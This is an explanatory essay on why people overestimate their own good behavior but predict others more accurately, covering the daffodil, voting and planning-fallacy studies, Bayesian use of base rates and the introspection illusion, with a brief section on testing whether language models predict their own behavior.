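# Why people predict others better than themselves, and whether language models share the error

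## What the gap between self-prediction and prediction of others is

People tend to overestimate how well they will behave, but they predict other people's behavior more accurately. Psychologists have studied this gap mostly through small acts of decency, such as giving to charity, voting, or cooperating with a stranger when money is at stake. The best-known demonstration comes from Cornell University, where students sell daffodils every year to raise money for the American Cancer Society. Some weeks before one sale, Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked the students in a large class whether they would buy a flower and how many of their classmates would. In the class, 83% said they would buy one, and they expected 56% of their peers to do so. When the sale was over, 43% of the students had bought a flower.

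A *self-prediction* is a person's forecast of their own behavior in a described situation. A *peer prediction* is a forecast of what another person, or people in general, will do in the same situation. The *self-other gap* is the difference between the two, which was 27 percentage points in the daffodil study. The *base rate* of a behavior is how often it actually occurs. A population has a base rate (43% of this class bought a flower), and so does a single person, based on how often they have bought one before.

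### Finding out which forecast is wrong

According to Dye (2010), in *Science Behind 'Holier-Than-Thou'*, an ABC News column that quotes both researchers, Epley surveyed about 250 students in a classroom roughly a month before the sale. Each student made one prediction about themselves and another about the rest of the room. A couple of days after the sale, the researchers returned to the classroom and asked who had bought a daffodil.

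Without that return visit, the study would have shown only that students think themselves more generous than their classmates. The students are one another's classmates, so correct forecasts for "us" and "them" would be practically the same. If 83% say they will buy and the same people expect 56% of the others to, at least one forecast is wrong, but we can't tell which from the forecasts alone. *I Eat Healthier Than You*, a paper on how people judge their own and other people's diets, lists three possibilities. People may see themselves too favorably and others about right, see themselves about right and others too unfavorably, or be wrong about both. The same 27-point gap could come from a generous class whose members underestimate one another or from a stingy class whose members overestimate themselves.

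We can tell these cases apart by measuring behavior. Only 43% of the class bought flowers, so the students' predictions were 40 points too high for themselves and 13 points too high for their peers. If 83% had bought flowers, the students would have been right about themselves and too cynical about their peers.

The 43% is self-reported, at least in Dye's account. If some students claimed a flower they had not bought, the true rate was lower and both forecasts were further off. The form of the self-question is a more serious concern. "Will you buy one?" can only be answered yes or no, and a student who puts the chance at 60% will naturally say yes. If everyone in the class put it at 60%, all of them would say yes, 60% would buy, and nobody would have misjudged anything. The peer question avoids this problem because it asks for a percentage. Rounding may well inflate the self-predictions,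 but it cannot be the whole explanation. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) describes a later experiment in which students gave their own likelihood of helping someone as a percentage and still overestimated it.

Asking people for a forecast can also change what they do. Dunning remarked to Dye that someone who has claimed to be generous then has to live up to the claim. This effect would pull the students' purchases toward their own forecasts and make self-predictions look more accurate than they are. To avoid this, researchers can ask one group for forecasts and put a separate, equivalent group into the real situation, which Dunning describes as the usual design. They can then compare the groups' averages, but cannot check whether the people who said they would act were the ones who did.

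### The same pattern in other acts

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. Each earns more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. Dunning reports a laboratory version in which 84% of participants said they would cooperate, while they expected 64% of the others to. In the real game, 61% cooperated.

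In the voting study, conducted in a large psychology lecture before a US presidential election, 90% of the eligible students said they would vote, and 61% did. Each student also gave a few relevant facts, such as how interested they were in the election and how pleased they would be if their candidate won. Another student read those facts and predicted whether the first would vote. These predictions put turnout at 67%. The 67% therefore combines predictions about individuals, each based on a few facts, whereas the 56% in the daffodil study was a guess about a whole class. Dye reports a different set of voting figures, in which people estimated turnout among their peers as a group. Of these people, 84% said they would vote in a November national election, and 68% did. They expected about 67% of their peers to vote.

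Dunning's 2013 article credits both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the 90% voting figure to the second study of the 2000 paper, but only the game seems to belong there. Critcher and Dunning (2013), in *Predicting Persons' Versus a Person's Goodness*, cite the 2000 paper for forecasts of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and of gifts to charity. The voting study compares voters with informed strangers, which fits Epley and Dunning's 2006 paper on what self-knowledge adds to a forecast, so it most likely comes from there.

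The table lists the four results. Its last two columns show the *level error*, the average forecast minus the actual rate, in percentage points.

| Act | Self-prediction | Peer prediction | Actual rate | Level error, self | Level error, peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% | +40 | +13 |
| Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% | +23 | +3 |
| Voting, peers informed about each voter | 90% | 67% | 61% | +29 | +6 |
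| Voting, in Dye's account | 84% | 67% | 68% | +16 | −1 |

Self-predictions stay between 83% and 90% across the rows, while the actual rates range from 43% to 68%. Much of the variation in the size of the error therefore comes from how demanding the act turned out to be. Peer predictions were least accurate in the daffodil row, so Dye's summary that participants were "right on the mark" about others fits the other rows better.

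*Strangers to ourselves?* (Dunning, 2006) reports that people also overestimate how likely they are to keep a romantic relationship going and to volunteer for an unpleasant laboratory experiment to spare a ten-year-old girl from it. All of these are things people approve of or hope for, and much of the evidence comes from students, so the results alone don't show that people make this error in every kind of self-prediction.

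Predictions about peers also depend on whether researchers ask about a group or an individual. Critcher and Dunning told 91 Yale undergraduates about a large survey of academic honesty. Some estimated what percentage of the surveyed students had been honest over the previous 30 days, and their average answer was 48%. Others estimated how likely it was that one randomly chosen student, known only by the initials LB, had been honest. They said 62%. Since LB could have been anyone in the survey, the two answers should have matched. People evidently judge a single person more favorably than a group, even when they know nothing about that person.

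A self-prediction concerns one person, while the usual peer prediction concerns a crowd, so part of the self-other gap could come from that difference in the question and have nothing to do with the self. If the same 14 points applied to the daffodil forecasts, a forecast about one random classmate would have been 70% instead of 56%, and the gap would have shrunk by half. This estimate is rough because honesty and flower-buying are different acts. The voting study is a better guide because the strangers in it made forecasts about individuals, as the voters did. The strangers' forecasts were still 23 points lower than the voters' and much closer to the actual turnout.

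### Level error and discrimination

So far the comparison has been between averages. But people's predictions about themselves can be too optimistic and still be informative. Nearly everyone might overstate their chance of voting, for example, while those who will vote state a higher chance than those who won't. Someone deciding which students to remind on election day would care far more about that ordering than about the average.

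*Discrimination* is the name for this second kind of accuracy: how well forecasts separate those who will act from those who will not. Write *f* for each person's forecast, as a probability between 0 and 1, and *y* for what the person did, with 1 for acting and 0 for not acting. Then

- level error = average of *f* − average of *y*
- discrimination = correlation between *f* and *y*

The correlation is 0 when forecasts have no linear relationship with behavior and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. Adding ten points to every forecast raises the level error by ten points but does not change the correlation.

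Dunning considers and rejects the possibility that people do much better than others on discrimination because they have known themselves all their lives. In one of the voting studies, people's forecasts of their own voting correlated .51 with what they did. Strangers given five pieces of information about each person's view of the election did almost as well, at .48. Squaring these correlations shows that people's own forecasts accounted for about 26% of the variation in voting, and the strangers' forecasts for about 23%.

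The two measures partly depend on each other when forecasts are yes or no, because if almost everyone says yes, the forecasts can do little to distinguish people who will act from people who won't. Suppose that 90 of 100 students say they will vote and 61 do. Even if all ten who said no stay home, the correlation is only about .42. The reported .51 must therefore come from graded forecasts, such as a percentage likelihood, or from a voting study with different rates.

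Studies of other behavior show a similar pattern. *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction* (Helzer and Dunning, 2012) reports that self-predictions and peer predictions correlated equally with later outcomes, but that peers avoided much of the overoptimism. Acquaintances sometimes do better on both measures. Dunning's 2006 article cites research in which roommates' ratings predicted the survival of college romances better than the partners' own impressions did, and in which junior doctors' ratings of one another strongly predicted results on a surgical exam while their self-ratings did not.

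*The mixed blessings of self-knowledge for behavioral prediction* (Epley and Dunning, 2006) reports that knowing about the person in question helps a forecaster sort people by how they will behave, but also pushes the average forecast further from the truth. These are the "enhanced discrimination" and "exacerbated bias" of the paper's subtitle, where bias means level error.

A hypothetical example shows how both can happen at once. In a group of 100 students, 50 are keen on the election and 50 are lukewarm. 80% of the keen students and 42% of the lukewarm ones will vote, which makes 61% overall. An outsider who knows only the overall rate forecasts 61% for everybody. This forecast has no level error, but it also has no discrimination, because it is the same for every student. When the students forecast for themselves, the keen ones say 100% and the lukewarm ones say 80%. These forecasts correctly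 separate the two groups, but they average 90%, which is 29 points too high.

A common overall score is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The outsider scores 0.24 and the students score 0.29, so the outsider does better even though only the students know anything about individuals. Subtracting 29 points from every student's forecast would lower their score to 0.21, which is better than the outsider's. Anyone who knows the population base rate and is willing to use it can easily correct this kind of level error. A lack of discrimination is harder to correct, because adjusting the average doesn't show who the likely voters are.

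The near-tie between .51 and .48 is compatible with the claim that self-knowledge improves discrimination, because the strangers in the voting study had read a small portion of what the voters knew about themselves. This information seems to improve discrimination for anyone who has it. But most of the overshoot was absent among the strangers, whose forecasts were 6 points too high on average, compared with 29 for the voters. The voters did know more than the strangers, so some further private knowledge, such as a firm intention to vote, may have caused their larger overshoot. It therefore remains unclear whether the error comes from the knowledge itself or from how people use it when forecasting their own behavior.

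### Four explanations

Psychologists have offered four main explanations for why people do not turn their fair judgment of others on themselves.

People may neglect population base rates, predicting their own behavior without asking how often people in general do the same thing. The last two studies in Epley and Dunning's 2000 paper offered evidence for this. People may suffer from an *introspection illusion*, giving their own intentions and feelings more weight as evidence than these deserve, and more than they would give another person's. They may overlook *situational forces* when they picture themselves, though they allow for such forces in others. These forces are features of the circumstances, such as the presence of bystanders, that change what people do. Or people may want to think well of themselves. This *self-enhancement motive* is also a common explanation for the *better-than-average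 effect*, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above the average person on desirable traits.

More than one of these accounts can apply to the same forecast. A student who says she will certainly buy a daffodil may be relying on her good intentions, forgetting that she seldom carries cash, enjoying the thought of her own generosity, and not considering how many people usually buy one. The daffodil figures fit all four accounts, so telling them apart requires experiments in which they predict different results.

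### Language models

Researchers can also ask language models to predict their own behavior. Developers first train a model to predict text from a large collection, most of it written by people (*pretraining*), and then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant (*post-training*). When someone asks the finished model what it would do in a given situation, its answer might reflect its own tendencies, what people write about themselves, or how its developers have trained an assistant to talk. Researchers can check the answer as Epley and Dunning checked their students' predictions, by comparing it with measured behavior. Instead of asking for a prediction about peers, they can ask a *generic-agent question*, about what capable AI agents in general would do. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' answers to abstract questions about themselves had an average correlation of +0.04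 with their behavior, compared with +0.16 for their answers about a generic agent. Both correlations measure discrimination, not level, so they leave open whether models also predict better behavior than they show.

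## Neglecting how often people in general act

A student who expects 56% of her classmates to buy a daffodil should also start from 56% when estimating her own chance of buying one, unless she has some reason to think she is unusual. According to the base-rate explanation of the self-other gap, people start from such a number when they predict what others will do, but not when they predict their own behavior.

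Someone whose forecast is too high may not know how often people in general act, so the error alone doesn't show that they neglected the rate. A better test is to give people the rate and see how far their forecasts move, and whether their forecasts about others move further. Epley and Dunning examined this question in the last two studies of their 2000 paper. They found that people were unwilling to consult population base rates when predicting their own behavior, but more willing to use them when predicting what others would do. They offered this as only part of the reason self-predictions are less accurate.

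"Unwilling" may be too strong. Social psychologists also study base rates as consensus information, meaning facts about how most people behave. *Self-monitoring and self-protective biases in use of consensus information* reports two studies in which people used this information to predict their own behavior, although some social psychologists had argued that people ignore it and rely on their personal histories. This result is compatible with Epley and Dunning's, which compared self with others, because people can give the base rate a little weight when predicting themselves and a lot when predicting someone else.

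### What the rate tells one person

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. A 43% chance, the actual rate of buying in the daffodil class, is therefore odds of 0.43/0.57, or about 0.75. Bayes' theorem tells a person how to combine a population rate with what she knows about herself:

posterior odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of her private evidence. It is how common that evidence is among people who will act, divided by how common it is among people who won't.

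Suppose the evidence is fondness for the charity, which 90% of future buyers feel, along with 60% of the students who won't buy. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so a fond student has odds of 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.13, which is a probability of 53%. For a student who isn't fond of the charity, the ratio is 10% over 40%, or 0.25, and the probability is 16%. To reach 83%, a student would need evidence about 6.5 times as common among buyers as among non-buyers. Warm feelings about a good cause are unlikely to be such strong evidence, because many people who don't buy a flower have them too.

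Neglect of the base rate can be partial. In logarithms the rule becomes a sum, and the base rate can carry a weight *w*:

log posterior odds = *w* × log base-rate odds + log likelihood ratio

With *w* = 1, this is Bayes' theorem. With *w* = 0, the base rate has no effect, and the person reasons as if the act had a 50% chance before she considered her own evidence. In these terms, the base-rate explanation is that *w* is lower when people predict themselves than when they predict their peers.

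Dawes (1999) argued in *A message from psychologists to economists* that people have trouble using a frequency unless a causal story comes with it. In one well-known problem, a taxi has caused a hit-and-run accident, and visibility was too poor for anyone to be sure of its color. People who learn that 90% of taxi accidents involve blue taxis often ignore the figure if the reason given is that 90% of the town's taxis are blue. They use it if the reason given is that the blue company hires bad drivers and trains them poorly, although the figure is equally informative in both cases.

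Dawes also pointed out that people readily apply some population rates to themselves. A patient who hears that one treatment succeeds twice as often as another will usually want the better one, without knowing how either works. Yet many people would find it almost insulting to hear that their income predicts their vote. Dawes offered these as everyday observations, not experiments, but they suggest that people accept that their bodies work like other people's and resist the same inference about acts they believe their own reasons decide, such as voting or giving to charity.

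A student might object that the class rate doesn't apply to her because she isn't a classmate drawn at random. Dawes answered a similar objection in a debate about the reverse inference, from one's own choices to other people's. In his example, either 1/3 or 2/3 of people would say yes to a question, and the two rates are equally likely. Before anyone answers, the probability that any one person will say yes is 1/2. A single "yes" makes the higher rate twice as likely as the lower one, so the probability that another person will say yes rises to (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, or about 56%.

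If a person's own "yes" is evidence about her classmates, then a classmate's "yes" is equally good evidence about her, as long as she has no particular reason to think they differ. Three classmates who all say yes would raise her estimate to 63%. Answers from a whole class would make her almost certain which of the two rates is the true one.

Thinking oneself different from others can also make predictions less accurate. Dawes described a study in which students in Oregon guessed how the majority of Berkeley students had answered items on a personality questionnaire. They were quite accurate when they expected the majority to answer as they had themselves, but had no accuracy when they expected the majority to differ from them. Personality items are very different from charitable acts, though, and the students were predicting others rather than themselves.

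### Could the 83% be right?

Forecasts are *well calibrated* if events happen as often as the forecasts imply: of all the people who put their chance of acting at 70%, 70% act, and so on for every other figure. The average of well-calibrated forecasts must equal the actual rate. To see why, sort people into groups by their forecasts. Within each group the share who act equals the forecast, so adding up the groups gives the same total for forecasts and for acts. In symbols, with *f* for the forecast and *y* for the outcome,

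E[*y*] = E[ E[*y* | *f*] ] = E[*f*]

Private evidence spreads forecasts out around the base rate without raising their average, no matter how much of it people have. In the example above, about 73 students in 100 are fond of the charity and put their chance at 53%, while the other 27 put theirs at 16%, so the average is 43%. If all the students knew for certain what they would do, 43 would say 100% and 57 would say 0%, and the average would still be 43%. Any one student may therefore have a good reason to go above the base rate, even though the class average should not be above it.

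Bad luck that affects everyone, such as rain on the day of the sale, can make even a well-calibrated class buy fewer flowers than it forecast. But rain would make peer predictions wrong too, and it wouldn't make self-predictions too high in study after study.

The yes/no question is a more serious problem, because the equality holds only for probabilities. In the example, all 73 students who are fond of the charity would truthfully say yes, but only 43 students in the class will buy.

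If students are calibrated and say yes whenever their probability of buying is at least one half, then at least half of those who say yes will buy. Since 43% bought, the share who say yes can be at most twice that, or 86%. The students' 83% is just below this limit, so the figure that opens most accounts of this research is not by itself proof of error.

The gap between the 83% of students who said they would buy a flower and the 43% who did comes very close to showing that their predictions were miscalibrated. In a calibrated class, those who said yes could have an average probability of buying no higher than 0.43/0.83, or 52%. If students say yes only when they think they are at least 50% likely to buy, nearly all of them would have to regard the purchase as a coin toss. The 17 of every 100 students who said no could also supply no more than one or two of the 43 buyers. If three of them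 had bought a flower, only 40 of the 83 who said yes would have, which is 48% and below the 50% minimum. Real classes probably contain some students who are nearly sure they will buy and some who say no and then change their minds at the stall.

Counting how many of those who said yes went on to buy would settle the question, but Dunning gives only the totals for the class. His figures for voting and the Prisoner's Dilemma are an even weaker test if people answered yes or no. With an actual rate of 61%, everyone in a calibrated group could put their own chance at 61% and answer yes.

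The students' estimate of their peers makes the yes/no problem worse. A student who believed that 56% of the class would buy, and thought herself typical, would put her own chance at 56% and say yes. If every student reasoned this way, 100% would predict that they would buy and each would predict that 56% of her peers would, even though none thought herself better than the others. Their only error would be to overestimate the class's buying rate, and therefore their own chance of buying, by 13 points.

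Forecasts given as probabilities avoid the problem, as in the helping experiment that Dunning describes. Students considered what they would do if they were alone when a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. They put their own likelihood of helping at roughly 90% and expected 72% of other students to help. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% of the people who were alone helped. However well the students knew themselves, an average forecast of 90% can't be calibrated against a rate of 50%. The peer forecast was also 22 points too high, so knowing the true base rate would have improved both forecasts. But the students' forecast for themselves was about 18 points higher still than the rate they expected of others.

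### The inside view and the outside view

A person planning a piece of work can estimate how long it will take by thinking through the steps or by looking up how long such work usually takes. According to Kelly and Simmons (2015), a forecaster who takes the *inside view* treats the event as unique and asks what will happen this time, while one who takes the *outside view* asks what usually happens and uses base rates.

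The *planning fallacy* is the standard example of the inside view going wrong. The paper *Backward planning* defines it as underestimating how long a task will take even while realizing that similar tasks have taken longer in the past. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their senior theses. On average, the students expected to need 33.9 days, or 27.4 if everything went as well as possible and 48.6 if everything went as badly as possible. They took an average of 55.5 days, about a week longer than the average worst-case forecast. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Rounding to yes or no can't account for the error, because these forecasts are numbers of days.

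People in these studies underestimated their own completion times but not other people's, so the self-other gap also appears in a setting with little moral content. Buehler and his colleagues also had people think aloud as they made their forecasts. They talked mostly about how the work would go and seldom about how earlier work had gone. When participants did consider past delays, they tended to attribute them to temporary or external causes, which made the delays seem irrelevant to the next task. A student who blames last year's late essay on a broken computer will see no reason to allow for delay this year, since the computer now works, even though something else could break. The optimism disappeared when the researchers had participants connect their past experience to the current task.

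*On the psychology of self-prediction* suggests that imagined futures mislead people because they tend to be idealized and oversimplified, and leave out the many other ways events could unfold. Part of the problem is that small chances of delay add up. A plan with ten independent steps, each 95% likely to stay on schedule, has only about a 60% chance of staying on schedule throughout. No single step looks like a problem, so a person who pictures them one after another expects the whole plan to stay on schedule.

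*Planning for the planning fallacy* describes how a project manager can deliberately take the outside view by collecting similar past projects, working out the distribution of their costs or durations, and comparing the new project with that distribution. It also includes data on one set of projects with little or no planning fallacy, so the error is not inevitable, at least when organizations do the planning.

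People can also take the inside view when predicting things other than their own behavior. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, a long series of experiments on sports forecasts, found that people who first thought about the details of a game gave less weight to the information that best predicted the winner. They had no influence over the result. In the five studies in *The overconfidence effect in social prediction*, people predicted how a specific peer would respond to various situations and said how confident they were. They were consistently far too confident, whatever kind of information they had about the peer.

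If details draw people away from base rates, the self-other gap could arise because people know so many details about themselves. Anyone who knew as much about someone else should then make much the same error. In the voting study, the informed strangers overshot far less than the voters did, but they knew so little about each voter that the result limits this version of the explanation without ruling it out.

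### A person's own record

Thesis writers who ignore their earlier delays are neglecting a personal base rate, not a population one. In principle a person's own record is the better guide, because it reflects whatever sets her apart from others. The difficulty is that it is often short. A standard formula combines the two:

estimate = (*k* + *m* × *p*) / (*n* + *m*)

Here *p* is the population rate, *n* is the number of times the person has faced the choice, and *k* is the number of times she acted. The constant *m* is the number of her own past choices that would get the same weight as the population rate. The more alike people are, the larger *m* is.

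Suppose that *p* = 43% and *m* = 4. A student who bought a flower at one of the last three sales should put her chance of buying at the next one at 39%. A student who bought at all three should put it at 67%. After 20 purchases in 20 years she could say 90%, and by then the population rate would hardly matter. A first-year student has no record, so she can use only the population rate and her private evidence.

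Someone who relied on a long record of her own behavior could therefore neglect the population rate and still forecast well. But people underuse their own records too. Dunning describes research he did with Helzer in which students predicting their own exam results relied too heavily on the score they were aiming for. When they predicted another student's result, they relied on that student's past achievement, which was the better guide. Helzer and Dunning give this difference as the reason peer predictions are less overoptimistic.

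People sometimes overestimate how well they will do even when they know their record. Simons, in *Unskilled and optimistic*, studied bridge players who judged their relative skill accurately and remembered their past results without bias. They still forecast better results than they got. Tournament chess players get even clearer feedback, because each has a public rating that changes with every result. Heck and colleagues (2024) found that they were overconfident even after years of this feedback, in work that the university magazine UCLA Anderson Review reported in *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*. Players may reasonably expect to improve at games of skill, but a person who knows exactly how she has done and still forecasts something better is not overlooking the base rate.

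### When it is reasonable to set the rate aside

A long personal record and strong private evidence are both good reasons to depart from the population rate. Someone on the committee that runs the daffodil sale, for example, can put her chance near 100% whatever the class does. The rate also deserves less weight when it is a guess or comes from the wrong population, such as last year's class when this year's sale is in a different building. The students' own estimate of the rate was off by 13 points.

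Windschitl, Rose and colleagues (2008), in *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism?*, considered a similar defense for forecasts about competitions. People judging their chance of winning think mainly about themselves and too little about their opponents. They are too optimistic when the task is easy, forgetting that it is easy for everyone, and too pessimistic when it is hard. The defense is that people usually know more about themselves than about their opponents, so it can be rational to give more weight to what they know about themselves.

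This defense can justify the weight people give to self-knowledge, but it doesn't explain the direction of the error. If self-knowledge were reliable and people weighed it correctly, some would forecast above the population rate and others below it, and the average forecast would match that rate. The competition results also show that focusing on themselves makes people pessimistic as easily as confident, depending on what there is to focus on.

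### Cause or consequence

Neglecting the base rate isn't inherently flattering either. A person who ignores it entirely (*w* = 0) reasons as if the act had a 50% chance to begin with. For voting and cooperation, where the actual rate was 61%, this would lower every forecast, so it can't on its own explain forecasts of 84% or 90%.

In the daffodil class, where the true rate was below one half, neglecting how often people in general act raises the forecasts only slightly. The table uses the same hypothetical class as before, with 73 students who are fond of the charity and 27 who are not. In two rows, the fond students overrate their fondness as evidence, treating its likelihood ratio as 6.5 when it is 1.5.

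| How the students forecast | Fond of the charity | Not fond | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the base rate, weigh the evidence correctly | 53% | 16% | 43% |
| Ignore the base rate, weigh the evidence correctly | 60% | 20% | 49% |
| Use the base rate, overrate the evidence | 83% | 16% | 65% |
| Ignore the base rate, overrate the evidence | 87% | 20% | 69% |

Ignoring the base rate adds 6 points to the average, and overrating the evidence adds 22. The exact split depends on invented numbers, but ignoring the base rate has little effect for any act whose base rate is near one half. In all four rows of the table, the same 73 students rate their own chance as better than even and would answer yes, so a yes/no question could not distinguish the rows.

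People who overrate their private evidence can seem to neglect the base rate even when they give it full weight. Suppose researchers tell one group that 43% of people perform an act and another group that 61% do. Someone with no private evidence should forecast 43% in the first group and 61% in the second, a difference of 18 points. Someone who believes she has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6.5 should, by Bayes' theorem, forecast 83% and 91%, a difference of only 8 points, because there is less room to rise above 83%. If self-predictions differ less between the groups than peer predictions do, people may be neglecting the base rate or overrating their private evidence, and researchers can't tell which unless they compare the changes in log odds.

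Kelly and Simmons ask why people fail to take the outside view. People may not think of what usually happens, or they may think of it and reject it because they believe this time will be different. The planning studies include examples of both. Some participants explained away their past delays, so they had thought about their record and dismissed it. Others became realistic once the researchers made them connect the past to the present task, which would be surprising if they had already considered their record and rejected it because of stronger evidence.

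Inattention to base rates thus probably causes some of the error, and it removes a check that would otherwise hold forecasts down. But it does not explain why the forecasts rise in the first place. People must also have other evidence that points toward the good deed, and trust it too much. When they forecast their own behavior, the obvious candidate is their intentions.

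## Trusting introspection and intentions

A student who means to buy a daffodil knows her intention through introspection, which is attending to one's own thoughts, feelings and motives. Her classmates can't observe her intention this way. But a good forecast also depends on how often an intention like hers leads to a purchase. She can't learn that by introspection, because it is a question about what causes her behavior. Psychologists first studied how well people identify the causes of things they have already done.

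### Explaining one's own behavior

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In one experiment, 152 psychology students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman, cleaning her filthy home before her mother visits, accidentally lets her baby daughter drown while washing her. Some students read the whole scene. The others read versions missing a passage about the baby's messy crib, a passage describing the baby, or both.

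All the students rated the scene's emotional impact and then looked at the two passages. Those who had already read a passage said how it had affected them, and the others predicted how it would have. Neither passage detectably changed the ratings, as the averages with and without it were within 0.1 of each other on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib said the passage had increased the impact. Two-thirds of those who had read the description of the baby thought it had affected them, mostly by increasing the impact. The students who had not read the passages predicted almost exactly the effects the others reported.

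It seems unlikely that the 86% were right about themselves, because the crib passage would then have had to sharply reduce the impact for some of the other 14% for the effects to cancel out in the average.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions by applying ordinary theories about what causes what, for example that squalid details make a sad scene sadder. An observer who hasn't had the experience can apply the same theory, so both will tend to give the same explanation, which will be right whenever the theory is right.

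People can also miss a cause that does affect them. In another of the studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings had the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They did not claim that people can never explain themselves correctly. Critics have since argued that people have more access to their reasons than these studies suggest.

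The results are also consistent with people knowing what they think and want. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, accept that people can accurately report the contents of their thoughts but often don't know the causes of their behavior. On this view, a student can be right that she intends to buy a flower and still have little idea how well that intention predicts whether she will buy one.

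### Four parts of the introspection illusion

People nevertheless treat their introspections as unusually good evidence about themselves. *The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) divides this tendency into four components. Suppose a doctor has accepted meals from a drug company and wonders whether the meals affect what she prescribes.

1. *Introspective weighting*: she searches her thoughts for a wish to repay the company, finds none, and concludes that the meals had no effect.
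2. *Self-other asymmetry*: when a colleague accepts the same meals, she gives little weight to what he thinks his motives are.
3. *Behavioral disregard*: she notices how often he prescribes the company's drugs, but does not look up her own prescriptions.
4. *Differential valuation*: even if he describes his thoughts to her candidly, they count for less with her than the same thoughts would if they were her own.

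The doctor mistakenly treats the absence of a motive in her thoughts as proof that the meals had no influence. People can also make the opposite mistake, treating the presence of a thought, such as a good intention, as proof that it influences what they do. Pronin counts both as the same illusion, although most of the direct evidence concerns the first mistake and comes from research on the *bias blind spot*, people's tendency to see themselves as less prone to bias than others.

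Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe a study in which some Harvard students rated their own susceptibility to a bias, such as taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances, and others rated the average Harvard student's. The students then explained how they had chosen their ratings. Those judging themselves had mostly tried to look inside their own heads for signs of the bias, while those judging their peers had mostly considered how people in general behave. In both groups, students who relied more on looking inside the head of the person they were rating gave lower ratings of susceptibility.

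This difference could arise simply because people can look into their own minds but not into anyone else's. In a follow-up study, the researchers therefore asked students which method would work better when a person judges their *own* bias. The students said that they would do better to consult their inner thoughts, but that an average Harvard student would do better to consult general theories of behavior. Since an average student has the same access to his own mind as they have to theirs, they must have thought their own introspections more trustworthy.

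### Sharing the private information

Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, went further and let some observers hear the thoughts of the person they were judging. As Pronin's chapter describes the study, participants took what they believed was a test of social intelligence, and all learned that they had done badly. The researchers recorded them thinking aloud about whether the test was valid. Participants then rated its validity and said whether their low score might have biased that rating. Each observer saw one test-taker's score and validity rating, and half the observers also heard the recording.

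Test-takers saw less bias in themselves than observers saw in them, and hearing the test-takers' recorded thoughts did not change the observers' judgments. If observers saw more bias only because they lacked access to those thoughts, hearing them should have brought the observers closer to the test-takers' view. The same thing happened in a study of the better-than-average effect, in which people rated their own traits. Pronin and Kugler also had new observers check the recorded thoughts. Most judged them genuine, and the results held after the researchers excluded the doubtful ones.

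The recordings were an imperfect substitute for being the test-taker, because people think more than they say. The recordings were also very similar to one another. Only 3 of 27 test-takers, and 1 of 32 people in the study of traits, showed any suspicion that they might be biased, so observers who heard the usual assurances of fairness had little reason to change their minds.

An experiment on voting avoids the second problem. Students in California decided how to vote on invented ballot measures, which the researchers had randomly linked to the Democrats or the Republicans. The students also listed their thoughts about each measure. Those who had consciously considered their party's position were more likely than the others to say that their party had influenced them. Observers read the same lists, but their judgments of the students' bias did not depend on whether the lists included thoughts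 about the party's position.

These experiments show that actors and observers value the same thoughts differently. The actors *over*value them only if the thoughts are poor evidence. The observers were probably right to ignore the thoughts in these studies, since most biases leave few conscious traces. Intentions are better evidence. Someone who intends to vote in an election is surely more likely to do so than someone who doesn't, and an observer who ignored that intention would also be making a mistake.

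Pronin and Kugler's evidence for behavioral disregard is weaker. Observers saw more bias in test-takers who rated the test more harshly (r = .48), but test-takers' harshness did not significantly predict how much bias they saw in themselves (r = .17). With 27 test-takers, however, the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation is about −.22 to .52, so the test-takers may have attended to their own behavior as much as the observers did. The study of traits has the same problem, with correlations of .34 for observers and .09 for self-raters.

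### Changing the signal or the trust

If people judge their own bias by what they find in their thoughts, they should admit to biases that they can feel. In a survey of travelers at San Francisco airport, Pronin and her colleagues found little or no blind spot for such biases, including comparing oneself with people who are worse off and underestimating how long tasks will take. So people readily admit to the second of these, the planning fallacy, yet the thesis writers in Buehler's study still committed it. Knowing about an error in general does not seem to be enough to correct a particular forecast.

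Other biases may differ from these in many ways besides how easily people can feel them, so Pronin and colleagues experimented on the feeling itself. Students at a selective American university read that their school might deduct 20% from the application scores of candidates from the Northeast. Nearly all of them opposed the plan, but it also irritated students from the Northeast, who took their irritation as a sign that they might be biased. The materials were on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that the color had been annoying people. Northeasterners who heard this saw less bias in themselves than the other Northeasterners did, because they now had another explanation for their irritation. The difference was barely statistically significant.

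Pronin and Kugler tried to change how much people trusted introspection. Some students read an article about unconscious influences on behavior and the limits of introspection, while others read an unrelated one. In what they believed was a separate study, the students then compared how susceptible they and their classmates were to various biases. Only those who had read the unrelated article showed the blind spot. This is good evidence that trust in introspection contributes to the blind spot, although reading about how often people fool themselves could also make students more modest in general.

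Introspection may not be the only cause. Pronin, in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (2007), names two others: the motive to see oneself favorably and the conviction that one sees the world as it really is. People with that conviction tend to conclude that anyone who disagrees with them must be biased.

### A less favorable test

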